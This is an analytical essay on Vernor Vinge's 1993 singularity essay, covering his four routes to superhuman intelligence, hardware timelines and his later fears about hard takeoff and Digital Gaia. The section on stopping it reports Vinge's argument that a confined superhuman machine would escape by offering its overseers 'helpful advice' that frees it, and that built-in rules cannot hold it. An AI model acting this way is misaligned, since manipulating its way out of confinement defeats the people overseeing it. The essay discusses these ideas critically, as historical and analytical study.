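# Vernor Vinge's 1993 singularity essay and its four routes to superhuman intelligence

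## What did Vinge argue in 1993?

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create an intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity and thought it might come about in any of four ways: through computers, through computer networks and their users, through very close links between a person and a machine, or through biology. Later writing about the risks of artificial intelligence has mostly concerned the first. All four depend on the same argument, so it is hard to judge whether the other three deserved less attention without knowing what Vinge was claiming.

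### How the essay came about

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University and left in 2000 to become a full-time writer, according to the SF Encyclopedia entry *Vinge, Vernor*. By then he had been publishing science fiction for thirty-five years. The obituary in the trade magazine Locus, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), nonetheless mentions the Singularity before his fiction.

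The word "singularity", in this sense, goes back to 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* includes part of a 2001 interview in which Vinge recalled how the idea came to him on a scientific panel. He thought that if anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be different, and people could not know what would follow because the creative impetus would no longer come from them. In a later talk, *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (2012), he added that this was in Pittsburgh, and that the roboticist Hans Moravec had disagreed with him there on a river boat. Moravec did not object to the word, but he said that a man who enhanced his own mind in step with the hardware would find the transition smooth and understand everything along the way. "And I intend to ride that curve," he told Vinge. The objection is a good one, because if Moravec was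 right, the future would be unknowable only to people who did not enhance themselves.

Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in an opinion piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He compared the coming change to the space-time at the centre of a black hole, which no one can see into, and complained that it made science fiction harder to write. According to the passage in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

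A decade later NASA asked him for a talk, which he gave at the VISION-21 Symposium of 30–31 March 1993, sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Most people mean this version when they refer to "the essay". A slightly changed one, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), came out that winter in an issue of Whole Earth Review that Stewart Brand guest-edited. In his introduction, Brand wrote that the idea had haunted him since he read Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), and that when he asked Vinge for something on the subject, Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on it. Brand added that Vinge specialised in distributed computing and computer architecture, which may partly explain why networks were on the list. He could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction. Nine of the thirty numbered sources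 in the NASA version are works of fiction, including two by Vinge himself.

The two versions differ only slightly and make the same argument. For the magazine, Vinge tightened his sentences and cut some asides, including a daydream about a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities and a remark that the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else on his list of projects.

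### What he meant by the word

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates entities with greater than human intelligence and, as a result, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an "essential singularity" in human history, as his colleague Stan Ulam recalled. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress so fast that human affairs could no longer continue as before, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he wrote, progress would produce only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

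According to a 1995 Wired interview, excerpted by Elon University, the Singularity is so named because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". One could seemingly say this about any future, and Vinge conceded as much in 2012. But he also claimed that the world after the Singularity would be unintelligible, not only unpredictable. Even if a friend could magically travel there and return with a report, you would not understand it.

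Both halves of the definition leave open what kind of thing the superhuman intelligence is. It could be a machine, a person connected to a machine, or a large collection of people and machines.

### The four routes

Vinge set out the possibilities near the top of the essay, in this order:

1. The awakened computer: someone develops computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. The network route: large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
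3. The interface route: the links between people and computers become so intimate that one may reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent.
4. The biological route: biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge never defined "awake", which he kept in quotation marks. The argument that follows depends on the ability to solve problems and design better minds, not on being awake, so it would apply equally to a machine with no inner life, provided the machine could design such minds.

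Vinge introduced the list by saying that the existence of several routes was "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". He gave no numbers, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If four routes are independent and have chances *p*₁ to *p*₄ of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄). If each route has only a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%.

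But the routes are not independent. Vinge wrote in the next paragraph that the first three depend in large part on improvements in computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, there are effectively two chances rather than four, and the 76% falls to 51%. In 2012 he told an audience that the paths to the Singularity all involve computation, "usually at very intense levels". Having four routes therefore adds some confidence, but much less than it first seems to, and a general failure of hardware progress would hurt most of them at once.

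### From hardware to runaway

Vinge based his date for superhuman intelligence largely on computer hardware continuing to improve along what he called an amazingly steady curve, as it had for several decades. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing within thirty years for the last thirty years. To avoid setting a deadline that kept moving, Vinge gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The essay's thirty-year prediction ran out in 2023, while its more careful window runs through 2030.

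Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-equivalent intelligence from computers until their hardware matched the human brain. He allowed one far-fetched exception, for which he cited his own novella *True Names*. Someone might build a human equivalent on weaker hardware if they were content for it to think very slowly. He thought it much more likely that the software would take many false starts, in which case self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

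To gauge how far computers were from matching the brain, Vinge drew on "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", a workshop held in August 1992 by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. The participants mostly agreed that minds can exist on something other than biological tissue, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the brain was at most a thousand times more powerful than the largest computers of 1992. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the time.

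The date depends heavily on how far hardware fell short of the brain. Suppose that hardware power doubles every eighteen months, a common figure for the trend. A thousandfold shortfall in 1992 would then take about fifteen years to close, which gives 2007. A ten-billionfold shortfall would take about fifty, which gives 2042, well after Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. Moravec's range, counted from 1992, runs from 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's window. But Moravec was estimating when hardware would match the brain, and Vinge expected thinking machines only some way past that point, so the awakened computer would arrive by 2030 only if hardware matched the brain well before 2032. In 2012 Vinge called both the projection of the hardware trend and the estimates of the brain's power "highly dubious", and he added that nobody had a good notion of the software.

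Vinge covered the next step, from human-equivalent machines to superhuman ones, in a single parenthesis. Most of the controversy in AI, he wrote, was over whether a machine could equal a human, but if it could, there was "little doubt" that people could construct more intelligent beings shortly thereafter. He gave no reason, probably because he thought it obvious that hardware would keep improving past the human level and that a mind running on one computer would run faster on a later one. Whether a faster mind would also be a better one is a separate question, which Vinge returned to.

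The last part of Vinge's argument is a runaway growth in intelligence. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

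Good had added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had left out the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge's version of the runaway is broader than Good's because he wrote of "entities" where Good wrote of machines. He argued that progress will be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. He supported this with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which works only through trials in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems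 thousands of times faster. An intelligence that ran such trials at much higher speed would differ from humans roughly as humans differ from other animals.

The analogy explains why a faster thinker would make faster progress. It does less to show that each new mind would find the next improvement easier than the last, which is roughly what runaway progress requires. Improvements might well get harder instead. Vinge did not raise this as an objection, although a version of it appears in his account of how the Singularity might fail to arrive.

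Vinge expected the singularity to arrive quickly and unexpectedly, perhaps even for the researchers who set it off, whom he imagined protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters." He wrote of what the world might be like a month or two later, or even a day or two later. He expected the approach to be more gradual, with two symptoms. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until true technological unemployment finally arrived. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to enter the culture. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

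### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge took up the question of faster minds and better ones in a reply to Eric Drexler, the writer on nanotechnology, who had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by keeping them confined. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut up in their own house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time.

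Vinge called this kind of superintelligence "weak superhumanity", meaning a mind of human quality that runs much faster. He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, it would experience three weeks as about 57,000 years.

Strong superhumanity would be a mind better in kind than a human one. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he offered an analogy. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enough to live through a thousand years of dog life, would produce a single idea that a person might have had. The implied answer is no, and the analogy suggests that humans may be similarly limited compared with some other mind. In the NASA version, he added that one might see something different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before it was sped up.

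Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence was really about the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the Singularity. The hardware curve leads fairly directly to weak superhumanity, given a human-equivalent program to run. Strong superhumanity needs the rewiring, and none of the curves Vinge cited measured progress on it. A sufficiently fast human-level mind might work out the rewiring for itself, but then the runaway depends on its managing to do so.

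Vinge thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's name for a mind made up of many simpler parts, though with some very competent components. Such minds would exchange information at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a single self might grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. It could be difficult to count how many minds there were.

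### Whether anyone could stop it

Vinge thought confining a superhuman machine was impractical because it would find a way out. He thought built-in rules were no better, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than unrestricted rivals. A ban would also fail, he argued, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

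This is a strong argument against a ban in one country. It is weaker against a ban by every government at once, the case Vinge raised, because "someone else" would then have to break the ban in secret. Vinge did not ask how hard that would be. Presumably it would be harder to hide a project that needed the largest computers in the world than one that improved the software on an office network, so the difficulty may differ from route to route.

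Vinge did not think the Singularity was certain. He wrote, "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and he tried to imagine what people would see if it couldn't. If the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were right in their arguments against machine sapience, or the pessimists at the workshop were right about neurons, he expected hardware performance to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work needed to keep improving it. There would be some very powerful machines, but no way to push them further. Digital signal processing might be awesome, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be an end of progress. This was a fair test, with an observable sign and an approximate date. Vinge returned to the possibility in a 2007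 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, which he lists among his nonfiction.

Vinge took confidence from there being four routes, yet in this passage he oddly described failure almost entirely as the failure of the first, the awakened computer. Penrose and Searle were arguing about machines. If they were right, that would count against the awakened computer, but it is not obvious why it would also count against a person closely joined to a computer or a person with a biologically improved brain. Stalled hardware would hold back the interface route but would hardly affect the biological one.

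Vinge wrote that if the singularity came, the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest. He suggested considering how people treat animals. In his account, a world run by superhuman minds would still use human-level minds as components in larger systems, and some of these would have a one-sided dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today.

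Vinge argued that people could still choose the singularity's starting conditions, and might make it less harmful if they could tell which conditions to choose. Returning to his list of routes, he observed that when people speak of creating superhumanly intelligent beings, "they are usually imagining an AI project". He thought that networks and interfaces, which he together called Intelligence Amplification (IA), were very likely a much easier route.

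## How could networks, interfaces and biology produce superhuman intelligence?

Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was easier than building an artificial mind. To build one, he argued, people must first figure out what they really are and then make a machine that is all of that. Those who amplify a person can skip both steps and work on the additions, because a human being already contains solutions to the hardest problems in building a mind.

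How much work this saves depends on what is added. Engineers can put words on a screen without knowing how the brain reads, but to design a device that connects to neurons they must know a good deal about those neurons, which removes much of the saving. The argument also assumes that an artificial mind would have to be everything a person is, when it might only need to solve problems.

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing. In his view, every improvement in people's ability to get information or pass it on raised their intelligence somewhat above its natural level. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. This is probably true, but psychologists wrote those tests for unaided people, and the maximum scores are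 not far above what the best of them can achieve. Many people with PhDs had good workstations in 1993 without bringing about the Singularity, so amplification evidently comes in degrees, and Vinge never said how much would be enough.

Vinge cited two ideas about evolution as precedents for building on something that already works. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms live together to the benefit of both, is the great driving force in evolution. Both partners survive in mutualism, but in Cairns-Smith's hypothesis organic molecules eventually replaced the crystals, which is a discouraging precedent if humans are in the crystals' position. Vinge seems to have seen this problem, since he returned to both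 ideas later in the essay when he imagined a mind that grows for so long that it may have no fellow-feeling with the person it started as.

The idea of amplifying intelligence was nearly forty years old when Vinge wrote his essay. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby treated intelligence as the power to select. He argued that any random process will eventually produce the right answer, so the hard part is picking it out. People can amplify their power to select by choosing something that will make further choices for them. For example, when Ashby decides which of two plumbers to call, he makes a one-bit choice (a bit is a single yes or no). His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 others, a choice of 15.6 bits. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people to set the goals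 and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a trained person and their tools, language and methods as a system that engineers could redesign as a whole.

Vinge cited none of these three in 1993, but he did cite his own "Bookworm, Run!", published in 1966, which was the first story he wrote that sold. Vinge says in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he began it in 1962, in his last year of high school, and wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His little sister told him that the plot sounded dull except for the part about the chimpanzee, so he made the chimpanzee the hero.

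Some earlier writers saw amplification only as a stage. Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most of its functions eventually, and he proposed human-machine symbiosis for the interim, which might last ten years or five hundred. When Vinge added comments to his essay in 2003, he reread I. J. Good's 1965 paper and found that Good had also suggested such a symbiosis as a step towards the ultraintelligent machine. Vinge went further, because he thought amplification could lead to the Singularity without a separate thinking machine. That would work only if the human part did not limit what the combination could do.

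### The network route

In Vinge's network route, much of the intelligence would come from the network's users, the "millions of humanly intelligent agents (ourselves)". He expected connectivity, bandwidth, archives and computer speed to increase together, and compared the resulting system to Margulis's vision of the biosphere as a data processor, but running a million times faster.

His example was USENET, a worldwide collection of discussion groups older than the web. He thought that the computer systems of 1993 would break down under their own complexity without the USENET "group mind" to help their administrators. He did not explain how the help worked, but a simple example shows it. Suppose a particular fault has happened to one administrator in a thousand. An administrator working alone will almost never recognise it. If 5,000 administrators read a question about it, the chance that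 at least one of them has seen it is better than 99%. An archive can then keep the answer for the next person who asks.

A group like the USENET administrators knows far more than any of its members. But its answers come from members who already knew them, so it has not had an idea that no member could have had. Vinge described two sorts of superhumanity, a human-level mind run faster and a mind better in kind, and the group is neither. The more promising feature of the example is that administrators used USENET to maintain the computers that carried it. If a group could use its tools to improve those tools, instead of just repairing them, that would be the start of runaway improvement. Vinge did not make this point, and he left the USENET example out of the magazine version of the essay.

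Vinge came closer to describing a group that thinks together when he discussed groupware, software for teams on a local network. He wanted people to regard a team's activity as that of a "combination organism" and to invent something like Rules of Order for it. The software would keep the group focused more easily than an ordinary meeting does, separate members' expertise from their egos, and make shared databases much more convenient than they are for a committee.

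Most of these proposals would help groups make better use of what their members know. Committees usually do this poorly because people wait their turn, defend what they said earlier and forget what the previous speaker said. Software that fixed all of these problems could make a team as good as the sum of its members. To do better, the members would have to combine partial ideas into something none of them could have produced alone. Good research teams already do this slowly, and Vinge did not say how much a network could speed it up.

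Vinge also limited the proposal to teams with a job to do. He warned that in a political setting the same automation would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. This limit also matters for the larger network, because Internet users have no common task, and someone or something would have to decide what the combined intelligence worked on.

None of this explains what it would mean for a network to "wake up". A network could become steadily more useful for decades without turning into an entity. Long Now's *The Singularity*, a chapter from a book about long-term thinking, attributes the sudden awakening Vinge describes to "some emergent property" of the Internet. But an emergent property is one that a whole has and its parts lack, so the phrase doesn't explain the awakening. Vinge also does not seem to have settled on how many minds would result. In the NASA version, the networks and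 their users wake up as a superhumanly intelligent "entity", which Vinge changed to "entities" in the magazine version.

Ten years later Vinge asked whether a compound creature made of humanity and its technology would be self-aware. He wondered whether intelligence needs self-awareness only within a limited range of sizes. If so, a network could become superhumanly intelligent without becoming self-aware, and people inside it would have to judge it by results, such as whether it solved problems that no person or small team could solve and whether it got better at this by its own efforts. Vinge did not propose such a test.

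### The interface route

The interface route needs only one person and a good enough connection to a computer. Vinge wanted researchers to bring people back into problems normally left to machines alone. His example was hill climbing, which searches for the best solution through a series of small improvements. A program doing this can get stuck on a solution that is better than any nearby but worse than one farther away. Vinge thought that a person with the right displays and controls might use intuition to help steer the search, although these problems often have far more dimensions than anyone can picture.

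Vinge proposed similar partnerships in art, where he admired the work of Karl Sims. In Sims's programs the computer generated variations and a person selected the ones that would produce the next generation, which is almost exactly what Ashby meant by amplification. Vinge also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, which he hoped would advance amplification the way admitting computers had advanced AI.

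Companies already sold decision support systems, programs that help managers choose between options. Vinge complained that these were too much like oracles. He wanted more symmetrical systems, in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. The difference matters because a person who only asks an oracle questions contributes very little of the intelligence, and it would be odd to call that person superhuman for getting good answers.

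In *The Technological Singularity*, a talk to librarians, Vinge (2011) described a division of labour that he took from David Brin, another science fiction writer. The computer portion would be a "neo-neocortex" that supplies as much processing power as the task requires, and the organic portion would keep doing what people have always been good at, wanting things and setting goals. Licklider had also given people the job of setting goals, but he added "at least in the early years".

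Vinge's remaining proposal, the most ordinary, was for interfaces that did not keep people in one spot in front of a computer. He noted that companies were already working hard on them because the commercial advantages were plain. By 2011 he considered the smartphone the most spectacular progress on this route. The eventual goal was to give people information as fast as they could recall it from memory, and often solutions as fast as they could think of problems.

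Vinge's path to superhuman intelligence includes tools as ordinary as portable computers, and Engelbart had an argument for why such tools could matter. He imagined a writing machine that could copy any passage the user swept with a stylus. A writer could use it to put down thoughts in any order and quickly rearrange them, and so keep track of a more complicated train of thought. That would make more complicated working methods practical, which might in turn suggest other tools. Engelbart thought a change to one low-level skill could spread this way through everything a person does.

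Licklider's record of his own working hours in 1957 gives a rough idea of how large the gain might be. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, and making other people's figures comparable. If a computer had done all of this instantly, leaving him only the other 15%, he would have worked about 6.7 times as fast. That is a large gain, but far smaller than the one Vinge imagined for a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters. The estimate also rests on one man's records, though Licklider feared that he was typical. The true gain could be greater, because he admitted that he had chosen which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

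### Direct links to the brain

Vinge considered connecting computers to nerves to get past the keyboard and the screen. The speed of the connection interested him partly because a faster link carries more information. Near the end of the essay, he also suggested that a world of superhuman minds might have rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth between them. On that view, a fast enough link would make a person and a computer one self instead of two parties having a conversation.

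Vinge began with artificial limbs, for which researchers could already make devices that passed signals between nerves and silicon. Direct links to the brain also seemed feasible to him at low data rates. The brain is good at learning, so surgeons might not have to pick exactly the right neurons. He thought that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus.

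Ashby counted an equation of thirteen symbols, each drawn from a set of fifty, as 73 bits, or about 5.6 bits a symbol. At 100 bits a second, a patient could therefore send about eighteen characters, or nearly three words, every second, which is roughly the speed of ordinary speech. This would transform the patient's life, but it would only restore an ability most people already have.

Vinge thought that plugging into the optic nerve might allow about 1 Mbit a second, ten thousand times as much. By the same reckoning, this is about 177,000 characters a second, enough for a fair-sized novel every three seconds. In his 2011 talk, Vinge put all of classical Greek literature at about 250 megabytes, which the optic link could deliver in 33 minutes and the slower link in about 231 days.

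But a person would still have to read the Greek literature that a computer delivered to the brain. The optic nerve already carries a great deal of information when someone looks at a page, yet most people read only about four words a second, or roughly 135 bits by Ashby's count. The delay must therefore occur after the optic nerve, and a computer that took over the nerve would do much the same job as a very good screen. People take in pictures faster than they read, which is a reason to design better displays, but people can see those without surgery.

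Vinge had understood this problem as a teenager. Norman, the chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!", has a computer joined to his brain, and through an oversight it stays connected to United States government files. At the peak he draws about 10¹⁴ bits a day from them, more than a thousand times the optic nerve figure. He can hardly look at a truck without its maintenance manual running through his head, and when he calls up the wrong memory in an emergency, he screams at the flood of cross-references. Norman hopes that with practice he will learn to pick out only the facts he needs. He lacks what Ashby called selection, which more bandwidth does not provide.

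Vinge acknowledged in the essay that a fast link would be hard to build. Surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely, and they would first need to know the fine-scale architecture of vision. This weakens his argument that amplification is easier, because the work now requires much of the understanding of the brain that it was supposed to make unnecessary. He thought the problem became "vastly more intractable" if the link was to add to the brain's existing paths and not just use one of them, and that simply putting a grid of receivers into a brain would not achieve this.

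### The biological route

To get around this difficulty, Vinge suggested putting the grid in while the brain was still forming. He proposed experiments on animal embryos that would give the developing brain access to complex simulated neural structures. The idea is presumably that the brain would wire itself to the grid as it does to the eyes, so nobody would need to know the right connections in advance. He expected no success at amplification in the first years, but thought the work might eventually produce animals with additional senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

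This method joins biology to hardware and would be slow. Nobody could apply it to an adult, and a child who received such a grid before birth would take about twenty years to grow up. Researchers would have had to move from animals to human embryos by about 2010 to produce the first amplified adult by 2030. Vinge did not propose human experiments or discuss whether they would be allowed.

The embryo experiments are the closest the essay comes to explaining the biological route. Vinge gave this route a single line in his list, without saying whether he meant drugs, genes or something else, or how large an improvement he expected. A drug that helped everyone concentrate would fit his description but would not end the human era. For biology to lead to the Singularity, the improved people would have to be clever enough to make further improvements, and if those worked only on embryos, each round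 would take a generation. Vinge did not explain in the essay how that could become the sudden runaway he described elsewhere.

In both 1993 versions of the essay, Vinge wrote that the first three routes depended on computer hardware, which implied that the fourth, biology, did not. In 2003 he corrected himself, writing that the fourth route "also depends on improvements in computer hardware", although indirectly. He gave no details, but he may have been thinking of genetics, where researchers need a lot of computing power to read and compare genomes.

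On this view, a general failure of hardware would hurt all four routes, but it would hurt biology least because geneticists need only enough computing power to analyse their data. If computers had stopped improving in 2003, biologists could still have made progress, though more slowly. But when Vinge listed the paths to the Singularity for the librarians in 2011, he did not mention biology.

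## Which route did Vinge expect first, and which did he fear?

In both 1993 and 2012, Vinge thought that the Internet and its users might well be the first to reach superhuman intelligence. He initially worried about what amplified people might do to everyone else, but by 2012 he was most afraid of a route that was not on his original list.

### The Internet in 1993

Vinge thought the worldwide Internet was moving fastest of the amplification projects he proposed to NASA, and that it might bring on the Singularity before anything else. He offered little evidence. He believed people vastly underestimated the Internet's power, and he took the anarchy of its growth as a sign of its potential. He was comparing the Internet only with the other projects on that list, such as chess teams and portable computers, but he probably meant that it could also lead to the Singularity before an AI project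 did, because he thought amplification was very likely easier than AI.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would also prove clearly safer, since it lets people take part in the change, but in the end he was sure only that his proposals might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly. He thought much of this deadliness was unnecessary in a world where losers copy the winners' tricks and join their businesses. But an amplified person would still have the old instincts, so a creature built from scratch might be more benign.

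This argument shows only that a machine could lack a taste for deadly competition, not that it would lack one or that its other motives would be any better. Vinge also argued in the essay that human rivalry would favour more dangerous machines over safer ones, so he had little reason to expect benign ones to win.

If the Internet woke up together with all of humanity, there would be no elite, but this did not reassure Vinge much either. He noted that one could see it as a nightmare too, and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*.

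### The fear of a sudden change

Vinge replied to a set of commentaries on the Singularity that the economist Robin Hanson collected in 1998. He expected the transition to be extremely fast, but he hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. The worst case he described was an arms race, which he thought might cause extinction. In it, two states each have a military project to build a superhuman intellect, and each is convinced that whoever succeeds first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to a few final hours, in which they take very big risks.

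The danger in the story would be the same if the two states were amplifying their generals' intelligence. It comes from speed and rivalry, so choosing a route based on humans would not remove it.

Vinge attached an essay to his replies that took a gentler view of competition. Bacteria trade genes, so a solution that loses in one place can survive elsewhere. Similarly, when a company fails, its knowledge and most of its people carry on. Vinge thought superhuman minds might compete like this, because they would exchange information so quickly that the boundaries between them would be weak. If he was right, the long run could be fairly peaceful. But the first amplified people would still be separate individuals with a strong sense of self, and they would have to get through the arms race before then.

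From then on, much of what Vinge wrote about safety concerned the speed of the change. In his 2003 comments on the essay, he defined a hard takeoff as a transition to superhuman control that takes a few hundred hours, and a soft takeoff as one that takes decades or more than a century. Vinge (2005) shortened both in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, saying that a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious warning signs, and a soft one would take years. He thought a hard takeoff might begin with an innocent experiment, a marketing coup or an arms race, and he found it very difficult to be optimistic about any of these.

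Vinge's case for taking a hard takeoff seriously rested mainly on analogy. In a March 2008 interview, later published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that early humans must have seemed impossibly quick to other animals, because they could learn a new way to hunt while their prey had to wait for evolution. He also recalled the Slammer worm, a malicious program that had reached practically every vulnerable computer in the world in about 20 minutes. But Slammer was a finished program copying itself onto existing machines, so its speed shows how fast a superhuman program might spread but is very little evidence of how fast one could make itself cleverer. Vinge admitted that most of his friends thought such a rapid takeoff terribly unlikely.

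*Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), an article published that June in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, set out five scenarios. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he thought any of them could happen by 2030. His example of a hard takeoff was a research group that tries variations on its general theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. This sounds like an AI laboratory, so the sudden event he feared was easiest to imagine with an awakened computer, whatever he thought about the Internet's chances of arriving first.

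In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of Vinge's February 2007 talk, Stewart Brand also wrote that artificial intelligences would drive the transformation. Vinge's own notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), define the Singularity more broadly, as the point when people "create (or become)" creatures who surpass them, which leaves room for amplified humans. Vinge may have put more weight on AI when he spoke, or Brand may have simplified.

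### Could amplification make the change safer?

In his September 2005 talk, Vinge argued that intelligence amplification might help produce a soft takeoff. Thousands of researchers were already working on amplification, and if they amplified their own intelligence, they might keep up with events as the runaway approached. The Internet could also let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow events and offer advice.

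Vinge conceded that amplifying human intelligence might not slow the transition. It could even speed it up, since researchers who think better would presumably do research faster. He was describing a way for people to stay in control during a fast transition, which works only if their abilities improve at least as quickly as the problem gets harder.

Vinge's friend Mike Gannis thought people should fear amplification. Gannis argued, much as Vinge had in 1993, that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. He said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and he patted himself on the chest. Vinge accepted everything except that last part. The joke sums up the problem fairly well, since almost everyone would trust only themselves to go first.

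Vinge replied that governments and others should strongly encourage public research on amplification, because nobody could ban secret military research on it. He added that as many people as possible should benefit, because humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom.

These replies address the worry about an elite better than the worry about human instincts. If amplification spreads widely, no small group can easily dominate the rest, but everyone who receives it still has the same instincts and more power to act on them. People would have to restrain one another, and they could do so only while nobody got too far ahead. Public research does not guarantee that nobody will, because researchers on a secret military project can read the published results and withhold their own.

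By 2008 Vinge was less worried about the elite. He told Orban that people who grew smarter along with their machines would probably be more benign than most past elites, but he did not explain why, and he still found the prospect unsettling. He made a fuller case for the public, saying that hundreds of millions of the world's six billion people were online, that almost all of them meant well and many were highly intelligent, and that together they had more wisdom than any elite. He also thought that suppressing a technology would leave it to elites or the military, and planning to self-appointed experts.

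At a conference on applied AI in 2010, Vinge was again more cautious about amplification. He said many enthusiasts found it a safe and comforting path because they reasoned, as Moravec had, that someone who kept getting smarter could follow what was happening. Vinge replied that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but added that it could also come gradually (Vinge, 2010). This seems to me his most defensible position on the subject, since it makes the danger depend on both human nature and speed.

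He also complained that for twenty years enthusiasts had concentrated on human-centred possibilities: amplification, virtual reality, and uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). In 1993 he had said that people who talked about superhuman beings usually had an AI project in mind. Both remarks can be true if enthusiasts imagine becoming superhuman themselves, while other people imagine someone building a superhuman AI.

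### "Biology doesn't have legs"

Vinge also said in the 2010 talk that biological life, for all its virtues, "doesn't have legs" in this context. He was discussing people closely linked to computers, and in 2012 he used the same phrase to explain why he had once looked down on crowdsourcing. He seems to have meant that brains have little room to improve compared with computers. If so, the remark counts against every route that relies on people, including the one he favoured, and not just the biological route.

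Vinge included the biological route in only some of his later lists. In September 2005 he listed bioscience as one way to achieve amplification, and in 2008 he gave it its own scenario, but he left it off the list in 2010. In the summer of 2012 he included biomedical improvement as a fifth path. Later that year he told an audience that he would discuss four of the five obvious possibilities, presumably leaving out biology.

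### Digital Gaia

Vinge came to fear Digital Gaia most. In this route, the world's small networked processors, built into ordinary objects, together become a superhuman intelligence. He hinted at it in the 1993 essay, writing that if networks spread into embedded systems everywhere, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". He did not treat it as a separate route until later.

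In a 2012 talk, Vinge asked his audience to imagine a processor in every manufactured thing. He guessed the world was about five percent of the way there. No single device would be especially smart, but each could identify and locate itself, and communicate with devices a few metres away and, through them, with any other device. Many would have sensors, and some could move or change things. This would be profitable because it would make the world more convenient. Vinge said that once it was in place, reality itself would in a sense wake up.

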